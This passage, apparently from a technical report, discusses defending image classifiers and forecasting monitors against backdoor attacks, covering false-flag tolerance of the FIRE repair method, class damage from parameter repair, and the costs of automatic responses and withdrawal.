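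FIRE tolerated some wrongly flagged images. On the same CIFAR-10 network, average accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell by 1.2 percentage points when 10% of flagged images were clean, and by 4.3 points when 20% were. Ordinary rejections include a much larger share of clean inputs: about 85% during the attack in the running example, and more than 99% in the rare-trigger example. With π = 1% and s = 95%, a rule could reject at most about 0.24% of clean inputs for four fifths of its rejections to be triggered inputs. FIRE is also biased toward changing the label, so it could turn correct answers on clean images into wrong ones. Before using FIRE, the operator should confirm some triggered inputs and find a precise way to select others. *RePAIR* (2026) applies a similar repair to models that label each pixel of an image.

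Changing the model's parameters can remove a backdoor more permanently, but may damage a few classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to repair an image classifier with 100 classes. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points. If that class were stop signs, the repair could be more dangerous than a light attack. After a repair, the operator should check each class and measure r0 again. The operator should also continue monitoring, because earlier studies that Song and colleagues review found that attackers can reactivate some suppressed backdoors.

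### Automatic responses and withdrawal

An automatic response can do more damage than the event that triggered it. Each alarm made the forecasting system that Han and Qu studied adapt more aggressively. On weather data with no added faults, this made the error during one event 12 times as large as it would have been without the response. With two other forecasting models, the response made the errors grow out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu conclude that such monitors lack "a response policy with bounded cost under wrong alarms".

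Withdrawing a classifier at the first alarm is sensible only if people or another system can easily take over. Permanent stopping reduced violations in Singh's banking experiment but also cut the work done by almost half. It could also let an attacker shut down the service by forcing enough rejections. The driverless taxi operator could first stop using the suspicious camera or restrict the affected routes, then withdraw the whole fleet if pasting the suspected pattern onto clean signs reliably changes the classifier's answers.
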